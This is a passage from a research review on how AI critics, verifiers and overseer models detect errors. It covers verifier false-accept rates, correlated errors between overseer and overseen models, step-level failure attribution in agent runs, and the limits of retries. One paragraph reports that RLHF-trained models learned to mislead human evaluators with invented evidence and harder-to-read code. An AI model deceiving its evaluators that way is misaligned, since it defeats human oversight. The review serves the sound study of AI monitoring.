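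Some newer models object to nonsense prompts much more often. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* describes a benchmark on which models generally accepted nonsense at least half the time until late 2025, when Anthropic's models began to object, eventually to more than 90% of the prompts. Arena describes a version with 100 nonsense questions, on which the Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models did far better than all others. For most other model families, turning on extended reasoning made the results worse.

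Models scored lower on Anthropic's own, harder test. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's results, Claude Mythos Preview rejected false premises 80% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 76% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 57%. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), one small model that runs on the user's own device confidently answered 69% of 110 questions with false premises, although three other small models did this much less often.

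Nonsense is also easier to recognise than a plausible misreading. In September 2025, "last fiscal year" means 2024 for some companies, so a critic has to connect the phrase with this company's June year-end to see that 2024 is wrong.

Another option is to tell the critic to refute the work. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 propose results in economic theory while OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, tried to break them. The pair caught three of its own false claims. This single worked example shows that an adversarial critic can find such errors, but not how often it does. There is no count of the errors Codex missed, and the final mathematics remains unverified.

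### Verifiers in TeamBench

In *TeamBench*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested critics in teams of agents on tasks such as fixing software and repairing data pipelines. A planner reads the full requirements but cannot touch the files. An executor edits the files and runs programs but receives only a short brief and the planner's messages. A verifier reads the requirements, the files and the executor's test logs, then approves or rejects the work. The operating system enforces these limits, and a script grades the result.

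The verifier therefore has most of the material a critic could use, although it cannot run tests itself. In one experiment, three small commercial models filled the three roles in every combination, over 2,025 runs. The verifiers gave a verdict in 1,083 of them. They rejected 6.6% of the submissions that passed the script's checks and approved 49.4% of those that failed. The false accept rate was 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 77% for Gemini 3 Flash.

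The published figures imply that about 28% of the submissions with a verdict were right, compared with about 43% of the approved ones. Approval was therefore somewhat informative, but most approved submissions were still wrong.

The other 942 runs ended without a valid verdict because of timeouts, software errors or unfinished turns. Counting each one as a failed submission that the verifier did not approve lowers the false accept rate to 22.3%. That figure applies if the surrounding system blocks work that has no verdict, but such a system would have blocked almost half of all runs for this reason alone. If the system released the work instead, about 77% of failed submissions would have got through, again assuming that every run without a verdict was a failed submission.

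Kim and colleagues examined 384 false accepts and found three common patterns. Some verifiers approved the work without looking at the executor's evidence, some repeated the executor's claim that the work was complete, and some tried to rewrite the code instead of judging it.

They also compared full teams with a single agent on 155 tasks, using Gemini 3 Flash throughout. On average, the team scored only 0.5 points higher. It scored 15.7 points higher on the fifth of tasks where the single agent did worst, and 8.8 points higher on the next fifth. On the remaining three-fifths, it scored between 6.8 and 10.1 points lower.

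Removing the verifier raised the team's average score by 5.5 points, and Kim and colleagues credit the 15.7-point gain on hard tasks to the planner, so that gain is not evidence that critics help. They blame the loss of about 10 points on the easiest tasks on edits by the verifier, but this explanation fits poorly because the verifier has no permission to change the files. Its messages might have led the executor to alter correct work, or the loss might come from splitting up the task.

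Chance may also explain part of the pattern. An agent's score on a task varies from run to run, and the bottom fifth includes tasks on which the lone agent was unlucky. If the same agent ran again alone, it would tend to score higher on the bottom fifth and lower on the top fifth. In the experiment with mixed teams, 29% of team-task pairs passed in some runs and failed in others, so this effect could be substantial. Repeating the lone agent's runs would measure it.

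The verifier's poor result in that comparison also comes from the most lenient of the three models. In a separate test of 90 tasks, the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 37.8% as a team with a verifier and 33.3% without one, a difference of only four tasks.

### A system that reports success with layered critics

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report a much better result from their company's financial analysis product. Their system has separate critics for code, charts and the final output, and each can send work back for another attempt. The writer and critic agents run on models from different providers. The user approves the plan before work starts.

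Of 522 customer sessions, 130 passed every critic on the first attempt and 392 needed at least one retry. The code critic accounted for 337 recoveries, while the chart critic and the final critic accounted for seven each. Users rejected the results of the other 41 sessions. The company therefore reports a success rate of 92.1%. In the sessions with retries, the extra attempts made up 39% of the computing charges.

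A session counted as a success if the user did not reject the result. If the furniture note had reached a customer with a margin of 9.9% and the customer had believed it, that session would have counted as a success. The true error rate could therefore be well above 7.9%. But some rejections concerned taste, such as the style of a chart, rather than errors.

The study also could not measure false alarms, because nobody had checked whether the rejected drafts were wrong. It counts all 392 sessions with a retry as containing an error, which gives a starting error rate of 75%. If the critics rejected some sound drafts, both that rate and the number of errors caught are too high. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues acknowledge this gap but argue that retries correct the problem, since a critic that wrongly rejects good work will eventually approve it. Retries may not always do so, because in the Tanveer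 experiment three right answers became wrong after a false alarm.

In a smaller test with a known answer, the full system correctly reconciled a set of invoices in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 6 of 10 for a single agent. The result is encouraging, but a gap this large could easily arise by chance in so few trials.

The results from the product and from TeamBench are compatible. Most of the product's recoveries involved code, where the critics could see what happened when the program ran, while TeamBench's verifiers depended on the executor's logs. Many of the product's rejected sessions involved a misunderstood request or an unusual case, such as a fiscal year boundary, that the critics lacked the information to recognise.

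### False agreement

Developers also use one model to oversee another outside pipelines, for example to grade answers or monitor a deployed system. If the overseer agrees with the model it is checking, nobody looks further. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study the errors this misses. They define false agreement as two models accepting the same false claim.

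Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between those errors. The rate of false agreement is then

FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap expected if the errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both models accept 0.5% of false claims. If the first model makes every error that the second one makes, the rate is 5%, ten times as high. A correlation of 0.3 gives about 2.5%. Each model's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how many false claims the pair will miss.

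Gorbett and colleagues measured these quantities for 15 open models on five sets of true and false claims. Much of the analysis uses probes, simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, false agreement was slightly higher across families than within them, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

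The formula shows why the benefit is small. If both models accept 20% of false claims, a correlation of 0.36 gives a false agreement rate of 9.8%, and a correlation of 0.26 gives 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but one model accepts only 15% of false claims, the rate is about the same, at 8.1%. A less accurate overseer from another family could easily be worse. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so it is better to test a particular pair on known false claims than to rely on the models coming from different companies.

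This seems to conflict with the finding by Lu and colleagues that critics from other model families help most, but the tasks differ. Their critics judged solutions that another model had written, and were especially lenient towards solutions from their own family. In the experiment by Gorbett and colleagues, neither model wrote the claims, so this leniency did not arise.

### Shared errors that contradictions reveal

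Measuring false agreement normally requires someone to label which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues show that contradictory answers can reveal some of it without labels. They ask two models about a pair of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "the margin rose" and "the margin did not rise". A model that accepts both has made an error, whichever claim is true. If both models accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false one.

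Suppose two models answer 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, so the check proves that the false agreement rate is at least 6%, while the real rate is 10%. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Its answers are consistent, so they look the same as correct answers.

When the models gave ordinary yes-or-no answers, the check revealed 71% to 98% of their false agreements, depending on the dataset. Much of that was because the models said yes too readily. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this, the range was 30% to 78%. The check finds least in models that rarely contradict themselves, which are the ones a developer would most want as overseers. In the furniture pipeline, an overseer that consistently treats fiscal 2024 as the last fiscal year will accept 2024, reject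 2025 and pass the check.

A system that sends only disagreements to a person also misses many errors. In the tests with probes, disagreement exposed about 40% of the more accurate model's mistakes on false claims, and the models agreed on the other 60%. Someone therefore needs to review a sample of the outputs on which the models agree. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector that uses the models' internal activity to choose that sample. On familiar datasets, 31% to 48% of the claims it ranked most suspicious were false, compared with 5% to 18% of claims picked at random. The detector was much less reliable on new datasets, and it requires access to the models' internals, which commercial providers rarely give.

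False accepts also occur in human review. In a small pilot study for TeamBench, 17 sessions paired one person with two agents. The typical session lasted three minutes, and 16 of the 17 ended in approval, although the work met only 79% of the grading script's checks on average.

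## Why flaws in polished output are hard to locate

A reviewer has to notice that something is wrong, find where it went wrong and explain why, and can do one of these well and still fail at another. One reviewer of the furniture note might feel that a margin of 9.9% is too good to be true but fail to trace it to the miscopied 83. Another might pick out the 83 but wrongly conclude that it came from a different column of the annual report.

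Reviewers may miss a flaw because it leaves no mark in the text, or because later stages removed the intermediate steps that would expose it. Fluent, orderly writing may also make reviewers less suspicious, and they may share the author's false assumption. Missing steps explain part of the problem, since detection in Singh and Pawar's pipeline fell as figures turned into prose. But models also have trouble finding errors when they can read every step.

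### Wrong plans with correct arithmetic

Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, tested how much a checker can learn from inconsistencies within a solution. LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small model Meta released in 2023, solved 27.8% of 1,319 grade-school word problems. A program tested every equation in each solution. It also checked whether the solution used the numbers in the question, computed the requested quantity, and took each number from the question or an earlier step. A classifier combined these signals with the solution's wording to estimate the chance the answer was wrong.

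In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18 a day. The model multiplied 16 by 3 to get 48, subtracted 3 and then 4 to get 41, and doubled that to get $82. Each calculation is correct, the solution uses every number in the question, and the answer is an amount of money. The checker estimated a 58% chance of an error, below the 68% threshold for flagging the solution.

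In a sample of 1,068 wrong solutions, 67.1% contained no false equation. Hegde's abstract describes all of these as mistaken plans carried out correctly, but the detailed counts suggest that only some of them were. Wrong plans with sound arithmetic made up 23.8% of the sample, and correct solutions to a misread question another 23.7%. The other solutions without a false equation must have failed in different ways, such as stopping early or leaving out a necessary step.

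The checker flagged 12% of the wrong-plan solutions and 18.3% of the correct ones. The comparison included only 180 wrong-plan solutions, so the difference could be chance, but the checker clearly could not pick out this kind of error.

In the egg solution, the woman starts the day with 16 eggs and has 41 left to sell. Anyone who thinks about what the numbers stand for would reject this, but the checker could not use that clue. Hegde accepts that the limit lies in the evidence the checker extracts, and that other checks might do better. The error in the wrong-year furniture note is harder to detect, because a rise in the margin from 8.0% to 9.0% is plausible.

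### Asking the same question with changed numbers

Hegde's other check uses evidence from outside the solution. A program turns the solution into a formula by matching its numbers to the quantities in the question. For the egg seller, the formula is price × (eggs × eaten − eaten − baked). The program then changes one quantity and recalculates the answer with the formula, while the model answers the changed question from scratch. The solution passes if the two results agree.

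When the price rose to $5, the formula predicted $205 but the model answered $450. With 32 eggs instead of 16, the formula predicted $178 and the model answered $72. The check rejected the solution both times because the answers didn't match the predictions. The correct answers were $45 and $50, so the model had neither found the right plan nor repeated its earlier wrong one.

Hegde compared the two checks on 847 solutions, including these groups:

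| Solution | Flagged by the consistency checker | Rejected by the changed-numbers test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 18.3% | 45.5% |
| Wrong plan, correct arithmetic | 12% | 77.8% |
| Misread question, solved correctly | 28% | 84.9% |

Across all kinds of error, the changed-numbers test rejected 83.6% of wrong solutions. Of the solutions that passed, 60.6% were right, compared with 31.6% of all 847, so a pass was useful evidence that a solution was right. A rejection was weaker evidence of an error, because about 80% of rejected solutions were wrong, compared with 68% of the whole set.

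### What should carry over to stronger models

The false alarm rate of 45.5% should fall with a better model, because a sound solution fails the test whenever the model gets the changed question wrong. LLaMA-2 answered only 28.6% of the changed questions correctly. Hegde expects this improvement but did not test stronger models.

In a separate check, the formulas extracted from correct solutions predicted the true answer to the changed question only 77.9% of the time. Even a model that always answered the changed question correctly would therefore reject about 22% of correct solutions, unless the program became better at extracting formulas.

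False accepts could become more common, because the test catches a mistake only if the model doesn't repeat it on the changed question. Here, 16.4% of wrong solutions passed because the model repeated its mistake. Tan and colleagues found that larger models make fewer errors that vary from run to run, but not fewer errors that they repeat. For example, if the test changes the furniture company's 2024 revenue from 800 to 900, a model that takes 2024 to be the last fiscal year divides 72 by 900 and gets 8.0%, as its formula predicts, so the wrong-year note passes.

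The 67.1% figure is also specific to this model and these problems, but the reason the consistency checker failed should apply to other models and problems. If a wrong plan produces steps that agree with each other, checking their agreement cannot reveal the error, however capable the model that wrote them.

### Naming the faulty step in a failed run

Researchers can use records of agents' work to test directly how well a reviewer finds errors, because the reviewer can read every step. In Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, a model has to name the agent and the step responsible for a failure. The correct answer is the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), the benchmark has 126 failed runs from teams that CaptainAgent assembled and 58 from Magentic-One.

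*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the original methods named the exact step in at most 25.5% of the first group and 8.8% of the second. In *Where Did It All Go Wrong?*, Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac (2025) report that random guessing would score about 19% and 4%. They had several differently instructed copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet analyse each run and vote, which raised the score to between 27% and 29%. On the Magentic-One runs, the method chose a step within five of the labelled one 61% of the time.

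The best result by October 2026 was much higher. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had a model map which earlier steps each step took information from, then trace suspicious steps back to their sources. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings, another compared two rankings, and the final answer gave five films in common instead of six. The second agent had left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth, and included the film just below it. The method found the faulty comparison by following the links between steps.

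With GLM-5.2, this method identified the exact step in 52.7% of the Who&When runs, compared with 17.9% when the same model read the whole record and answered directly. But the two approaches came within three steps of the label almost equally often (71.7% and 68.5%). A current model can therefore usually find the right part of a run on its own, and the method mainly helps it identify the exact step.

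Planted errors were easier to find than real ones, as in Mukherjee and colleagues' mathematics tests. To build Who&When Pro, a follow-up benchmark, researchers inserted errors into successful runs and kept the cases that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). On 300 of those runs, Deng and colleagues' method scored 80.3%, compared with 69.7% for GLM-5.2 alone. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because performance on them is "nearly saturated".

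The method was worse at classifying errors than at finding them. On the same 300 runs, it chose the right kind of error from the benchmark's list only 41.0% of the time. Such categories can overlap, though, so a wrong label does not always mean the model misunderstood the failure.

### Noticing a failure and finding its first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (September 2026), Rahman, Kim and colleagues used the same set of agent runs to test whether models notice that a run contains a mistake and whether they can find it. The benchmark contains 1,423 runs in software repair, computer use and biological data analysis. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Six models then read the runs and either named the first mistake or reported that there was none.

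The software runs included 306 with a mistake and 294 without one. The false alarm rates below come from the paper's precision and recall figures.

| Model | Flawed runs noticed | Sound runs flagged | Exact step named | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 21.9% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 48% | 26.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 34% | 12.1% | 30.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 7.2% | 17.3% |

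Two open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5-397B, identified the exact step 18% and 19% of the time, respectively. The best score on the computer-use runs was 32.3%.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that noticing a failure is much easier than finding it, but the F1 scores they cite overstate how well the models noticed failures, because a rule that flagged every run would score almost as well. On the software runs, GPT-5.5 had the highest score, 69.9%, and the rule would score 67.5%. On the computer-use runs, three-quarters of which contained a mistake, the best model scored 88.2% and the rule would score 85.7%.

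Locating the mistake was even harder than detecting that a run was flawed. When GPT-5.5 correctly flagged a flawed software run, it identified the step containing the mistake only about 27% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 38% of the time.

Mistakes come in clusters. In the software runs, 3% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40% of those that followed a wrong one. A reviewer therefore has to find the first of several wrong steps, and the later ones can be easier to notice. Invalid commands and other faulty actions made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes, which were more often errors of reasoning or planning. The last step is little help in finding the first mistake, because about 84% of failed runs ended on a step that looked correct.

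Sometimes a flaw has no single location. In about 43% of failed runs, annotators could not identify a turning point, and the failure seemed to build up gradually.

Run length may also matter. GPT-5.5 identified the exact step 63% of the time on the biology runs, where those with a mistake averaged only 12 steps. But these runs also differ from the others in subject, and the paper still has a placeholder for the results comparing longer and shorter runs within each subject. Training appears to matter more than size. Rahman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on labelled runs and report that it found first mistakes more accurately than the much larger models they compared it with.

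### When the labelled step is not the origin

Scores for finding errors are only as reliable as the labels they are based on. Rahman's annotators agreed well on where the first mistake was, with a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The task was harder for the Who&When annotators, who spent over 30 hours on fewer than 200 runs and disagreed more than half the time, according to *CORRECT* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026).

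A label can also mark a later step than the one where the error began, as Claude's review of failed runs for Wang and colleagues suggested. Some annotation rules make late labels more likely. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators did not count an agent's first failed attempt as an error because they considered it reasonable exploration.

Naagarajan and Streif found a more extreme case in customer-service runs, where many agents failed by giving up and passing the customer to a person. No action had made success impossible, so the label marked the point where the agent gave up. Replaying 596 failures confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of them (11.1%). On three sets of these runs, a rule that always chose the last step was correct 67%, 88% and 96% of the time.

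A model that looked for an earlier cause scored badly on runs where the label marked the point of giving up. On one set, Mistral-Small-24B matched the label 41% of the time, but 85% once its instructions explained what the label marked. Much of its apparent failure to find the error came from looking for a different point in the run.

When researchers test where a run went wrong instead of relying on labels, they often find that it went wrong early. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) covers 47 failed software runs and estimates the chance of success at different points by letting the agent continue from each. The decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through, and it was never only the last step.

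### Judging a diagnosis by whether the fix works

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) avoids the problem of labels by testing each diagnosis. It used 62 failed runs in which small models handled refunds, product recalls and stock for a simulated online shop. Thirteen current models read each run, chose one step and proposed a replacement action. A program restored the shop to its state just before that step, applied the replacement and let the original agent continue, repeating this five times. It then did the same with the agent's original action and subtracted that success rate from the replacement's, because agents sometimes succeed on a second try.

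Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most, by 51 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra raised it by 43 points and Claude Fable 5.1 by 36, although the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning effort. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On five of the 62 failures, no model succeeded.

The results also show why a single labelled step can be misleading. In one run, nine models chose to rewrite an email at step 43, while Claude Fable 5.1 chose to look up an order at step 34. The order lookup worked in three of five attempts, compared with none for the original action at that step. GPT-6 Luna's version of the email worked in four of five, compared with one for the original. Both fixes improved the success rate by 60 percentage points, but a benchmark with one correct step would have marked at least one of them wrong.

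Canale and Soulis also had five models watch runs in progress without knowing which would fail. Each model could replace one action, and only before a step that the agent could not undo, such as a refund. Each model intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs and in one to eight of 25 successful ones. However, these interventions raised the success rate of the failing runs by only 31 to 46 points.

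GPT-6.1 Sol did noticeably worse on live runs than when it diagnosed finished ones, with a gain of 31 points instead of 45. It often stepped in early and made the agent read a document or an order, but the agent could still repeat its mistake afterward. The other three models that did both tasks showed no clear difference. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, to monitor runs in progress and raise an alarm at the faulty step. They report that it outperformed GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

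### Planted errors and journal referees

Human experts also miss many errors in finished work. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the medical journal *BMJ* had accepted. They sent the altered paper to 420 referees. The 221 who returned a review mentioned two of the eight weaknesses on average, and 16% mentioned none.

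Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran a larger test in *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* They put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent the papers to about 600 *BMJ* referees. On average, the referees reported 2.6 of the nine errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference.

These counts may understate what the referees noticed, because a referee who has found one fatal flaw can recommend rejection without listing the rest. But referees who did not recommend rejection reported fewer errors than those who did, and fewer than 40% of them mentioned that the method of assigning patients to treatments was biased.

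Referees also concentrate on a few aspects of a paper. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) sorted the comments on 3,900 machine-learning papers into 23 categories. On average, one referee commented on 5.1 categories, and a paper's referees together covered 9.2. A single review is therefore not a complete check, although some of the other categories may have needed no comment.

Models from 2025 had trouble finding known errors in papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong et al., 2025) collected 83 papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3 found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known one. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao et al., 2025) planted errors in papers and let models name up to ten suspect passages. GPT-5 did best, finding 39.1%.

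The low precision in the first of these tests partly reflects the scoring, which counts a real but previously unknown error as a false alarm. In *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), experts examined 316 problems that a GPT-5-based checker reported in published AI papers and confirmed 263 of them (83%). A model can be useful for finding errors even if it misses many, provided someone checks what it reports. Newer models should do better, but the 2026 benchmark of machine-learning reviews still found that AI reviewers were less accurate than human reviewers and prone to inventing problems.

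### Whether polish makes errors more convincing

Several experiments suggest that style affects how people judge accuracy. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) found that human and model judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), people noticed fewer of the factual errors in a model's answers when the answers were made to sound more assertive.

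*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2025) found that longer explanations also made people more confident in a model's answers, although the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

Training can also make wrong answers more persuasive. Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people a few minutes to judge answers from models before and after such training. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about long passages and by 18 for programming problems.

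Smooth writing was only one reason the errors were hard to find. On the reading questions, the trained model supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Its programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed the simple tests that people were likely to try. So for code, the training may have worked partly by making the output less clear.

These experiments give some support to Ion's claim that polished text gains unearned trust. They do not test the more specific claim that polish makes the weak point harder to find, because participants judged whole answers rather than locating an error in rough and polished versions of the same text. Singh and Pawar's pipeline came closest to such a test, but its writing stage may have removed figures as well as polishing the text. Errors can also be hard to locate in unpolished text. Checkers struggled with both the egg solution,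 which is four lines of plain arithmetic, and the agent runs, which are unedited logs.

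## When retries help and when they repeat the mistake

When a check rejects an output and the system retries, the input to the new attempt largely determines whether the model repeats its mistake.

In a blind retry, the model starts again from the original input. In a retry with feedback, it also receives a description of the problem the check found. In a repair, it receives the rejected work as well and corrects it. In the furniture pipeline, the extraction stage might read the annual report again as a fresh attempt, while the writing stage might revise its own note as a repair. Repairing saves effort if most of the work is sound, but it also preserves any mistake the check missed.

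### How often one of several attempts is right

If each attempt is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. So

P(at least one right) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 0.6, three attempts include a right answer 93.6% of the time, and five do so 99% of the time.

The formula works for fresh attempts at a single task, but it can be badly wrong when *p* is an average over many tasks. A model that is right 60% of the time might have a 60% chance on every task, or it might always succeed on 60% of tasks and never on the rest. Three attempts would include a right answer on 93.6% of tasks in the first case, but only 60% in the second. A false premise that enters every attempt has the same effect as an impossible task. If the brief names the wrong fiscal year, for example, *p* is close to zero for every extraction run.

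In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) measured this effect on 128 competition mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solved a problem 27% of the time on average, so the formula predicts that ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The measured success rates for each problem imply only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Adding Gemma-7B would not have helped much, since it mostly struggled with the same ones.

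Research agents, which search documents to answer a question, also often fail repeatedly on the same questions. In *PANINI-DR*, Turali, Rajesh and colleagues (2026) ran an agent called SLEUTH eight times on each of 150 questions. Single runs were right 55.5% of the time. If the runs had been independent, at least one of the eight would have been right on 99.8% of questions, but at least one was right on only 70%. The last four runs correctly answered only one question that the first four had all missed.

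### The limit set by false accepts

A right answer among the attempts is of use only if the check accepts it and has not already accepted a wrong one. Suppose right answers always pass and wrong ones pass with probability *f*. An attempt then has three possible results:

- a right answer that passes, with probability *p*
- a wrong answer that passes, with probability (1 − *p*)*f*
- a wrong answer that the check rejects, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)

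Only a rejection leads to another attempt, which has the same three probabilities. However many rejections come first, the answer that finally passes is therefore right with probability

P(right, given that it passed) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If *p* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.2, the chance that an accepted answer is correct is 0.6 ÷ 0.68, or 88%. If *p* = 0.02 and *f* = 0.5, it is 0.02 ÷ 0.51, or 4%. The second case could arise when nearly every attempt follows the same false premise and the critic, which reads the task the same way, accepts half of the wrong answers. As with the furniture notes, more attempts reduce the risk of having no accepted answer but don't raise either percentage.

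| Case | Attempts allowed | Right answer passes | Wrong answer passes | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.6, *f* = 0.2 | 1 | 60.0% | 8.0% | 32.0% |
| | 5 | 87.9% | 11.7% | 0.3% |
| | No limit | 88.2% | 11.8% | 0% |
| *p* = 0.02, *f* = 0.5 | 1 | 2.0% | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| | 5 | 3.8% | 93.4% | 2.8% |
| | No limit | 3.9% | 96.1% | 0% |

In the false-premise case, a single attempt produces no accepted answer about half the time, so the developer at least learns that something is wrong. With five attempts, the pipeline accepts a wrong answer in almost all of those cases.

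Stroebl and colleagues made this argument and tested it on programming tasks. They used each benchmark's ordinary tests as the check and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were actually correct. Programs that passed the ordinary tests were more often wrong if a weaker model had written them. Some weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. They also varied the penalty for accepting a wrong program. When the penalty was four times the benefit of accepting a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even without counting computing time.

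They also found that accepted programs were more often wrong when the system allowed more attempts. This is consistent with the formula because tasks differ in difficulty. The easy ones pass early, so later attempts go mostly to tasks with a low *p*. If half of a developer's tasks were like the first case in the table and half like the second, 52% of accepted answers would be right with one attempt and 47% with five. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same formula for choosing training examples and calls heavy sampling a "probability amplifier" for solutions that rarely pass.

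Real checks also reject some right answers. If right answers pass with probability *t*, the limit becomes *tp* / (*tp* + (1 − *p*)*f*). For the 200 furniture notes, *p* is 0.8, *t* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.25, which gives the 93.5% from the earlier table. Lu and colleagues tested how well this limit predicts real gains in 144 pairings of 12 models, where each solver tried again until its critic accepted an answer. The predictions were closer to the measured gains with ten attempts than with three, as expected, because a system approaches the limit gradually.

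Using several critics to lower *f* can backfire. By Condorcet's formula, if each of five critics accepts a wrong answer 70% of the time and a right answer 90% of the time, a majority will accept the wrong answer 84% of the time and the right one 99% of the time. The wrong answer's chance of acceptance grows by a larger factor, so a smaller share of accepted answers is right. Iyengar found that panels of model judges had this problem on MATH-500 but not on the GPQA science questions. On MATH-500, a third of wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

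The value of *f* also depends on the model that writes the answers. On three programming benchmarks, Iyengar found that wrong programs from more capable models were more likely to pass the tests. This is compatible with the result from Stroebl and colleagues, because a more capable model also writes fewer wrong programs. Each fixed rule that Iyengar tried for dividing a budget between attempts and checks lost at least 2.5 percentage points in some setting, while a plan based on a small labelled sample of the task came within 0.8 points of the best choice.

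### Wrong answers that never trigger a retry

If the check accepts a wrong answer, the system never uses its remaining attempts. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (Rykhtik, 2026) measures how much this limits retries on 72 programming tasks. Two small models, Ornith 1.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B, each wrote a program for every task. If a program failed the public tests, such as the examples in the task description, the model got one more try. Hidden tests then graded the final program.

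| | Ornith | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| First programs that passed the public tests | 54 | 49 |
| Of these, wrong on the hidden tests | 17 | 9 |
| Final success with no retry | 51.4% | 55.6% |
| Final success with a fresh attempt | 59.7% | 62.5% |
| Final success with a repair | 52.8% | 63.9% |
| Final success if every retry had worked | 76.4% | 87.5% |

Even if every retry had produced a correct program, Ornith would still have failed on 17 of the 72 tasks. Including retries, 25 of the 69 Ornith programs that passed the public tests were wrong, as were 11 of Gemma's 62. These tests often checked very little. For 16 of the 40 Python tasks, the description had no runnable examples, so the tests only confirmed that the code loaded and contained the right function.

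Fresh attempts did better with one model and repairs did better with another, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### When a flagged answer is worth replacing

The public tests never rejected a correct program in that experiment, so a retry could not make things worse. Most critics do reject some right answers, and replacing those can do harm. Let *R* be the share of flagged wrong answers that a retry makes right, and *D* the share of flagged right answers that it makes wrong. If a critic flags *N* answers with precision π, and the system replaces them all, the number of right answers changes by

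*N* × (π*R* − (1 − π)*D*)

This is positive only if

π > *D* / (*R* + *D*)

The reviewing stage in the furniture example flags 30 wrong notes and 16 right ones, a precision of 65%. If every rerun has an 80% chance of being right, then *R* is 80%, *D* is 20%, and the break-even precision is 20%. Replacing all 46 notes with reruns repairs 24 and spoils about three. But if most of the wrong notes come from a misreading that the pipeline repeats, reruns might repair only 10% of them. The break-even precision then rises to 67%, and replacing all 46 notes repairs three and spoils about three.

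If a retry's chance of being right doesn't depend on the first answer, replacing a flagged answer helps when the retry is more likely to be right than the flagged answer.

Hegde, who derived the rule, measured both rates for LLaMA-2-7B-chat on grade-school mathematics. The same checker that failed to pick out wrong plans flagged 540 of the 1,319 answers, and 473 of those were wrong, a precision of 87.6%. Retries corrected 58 of the wrong answers (12.3%) but turned 50 of the 67 right ones wrong (74.6%), so the break-even precision was 85.9%. The checker's precision was only slightly higher, and the net gain was eight questions, which could easily be chance. Keeping both answers and choosing between them with the changed-numbers test gained 15 questions, which was still not a significant improvement.

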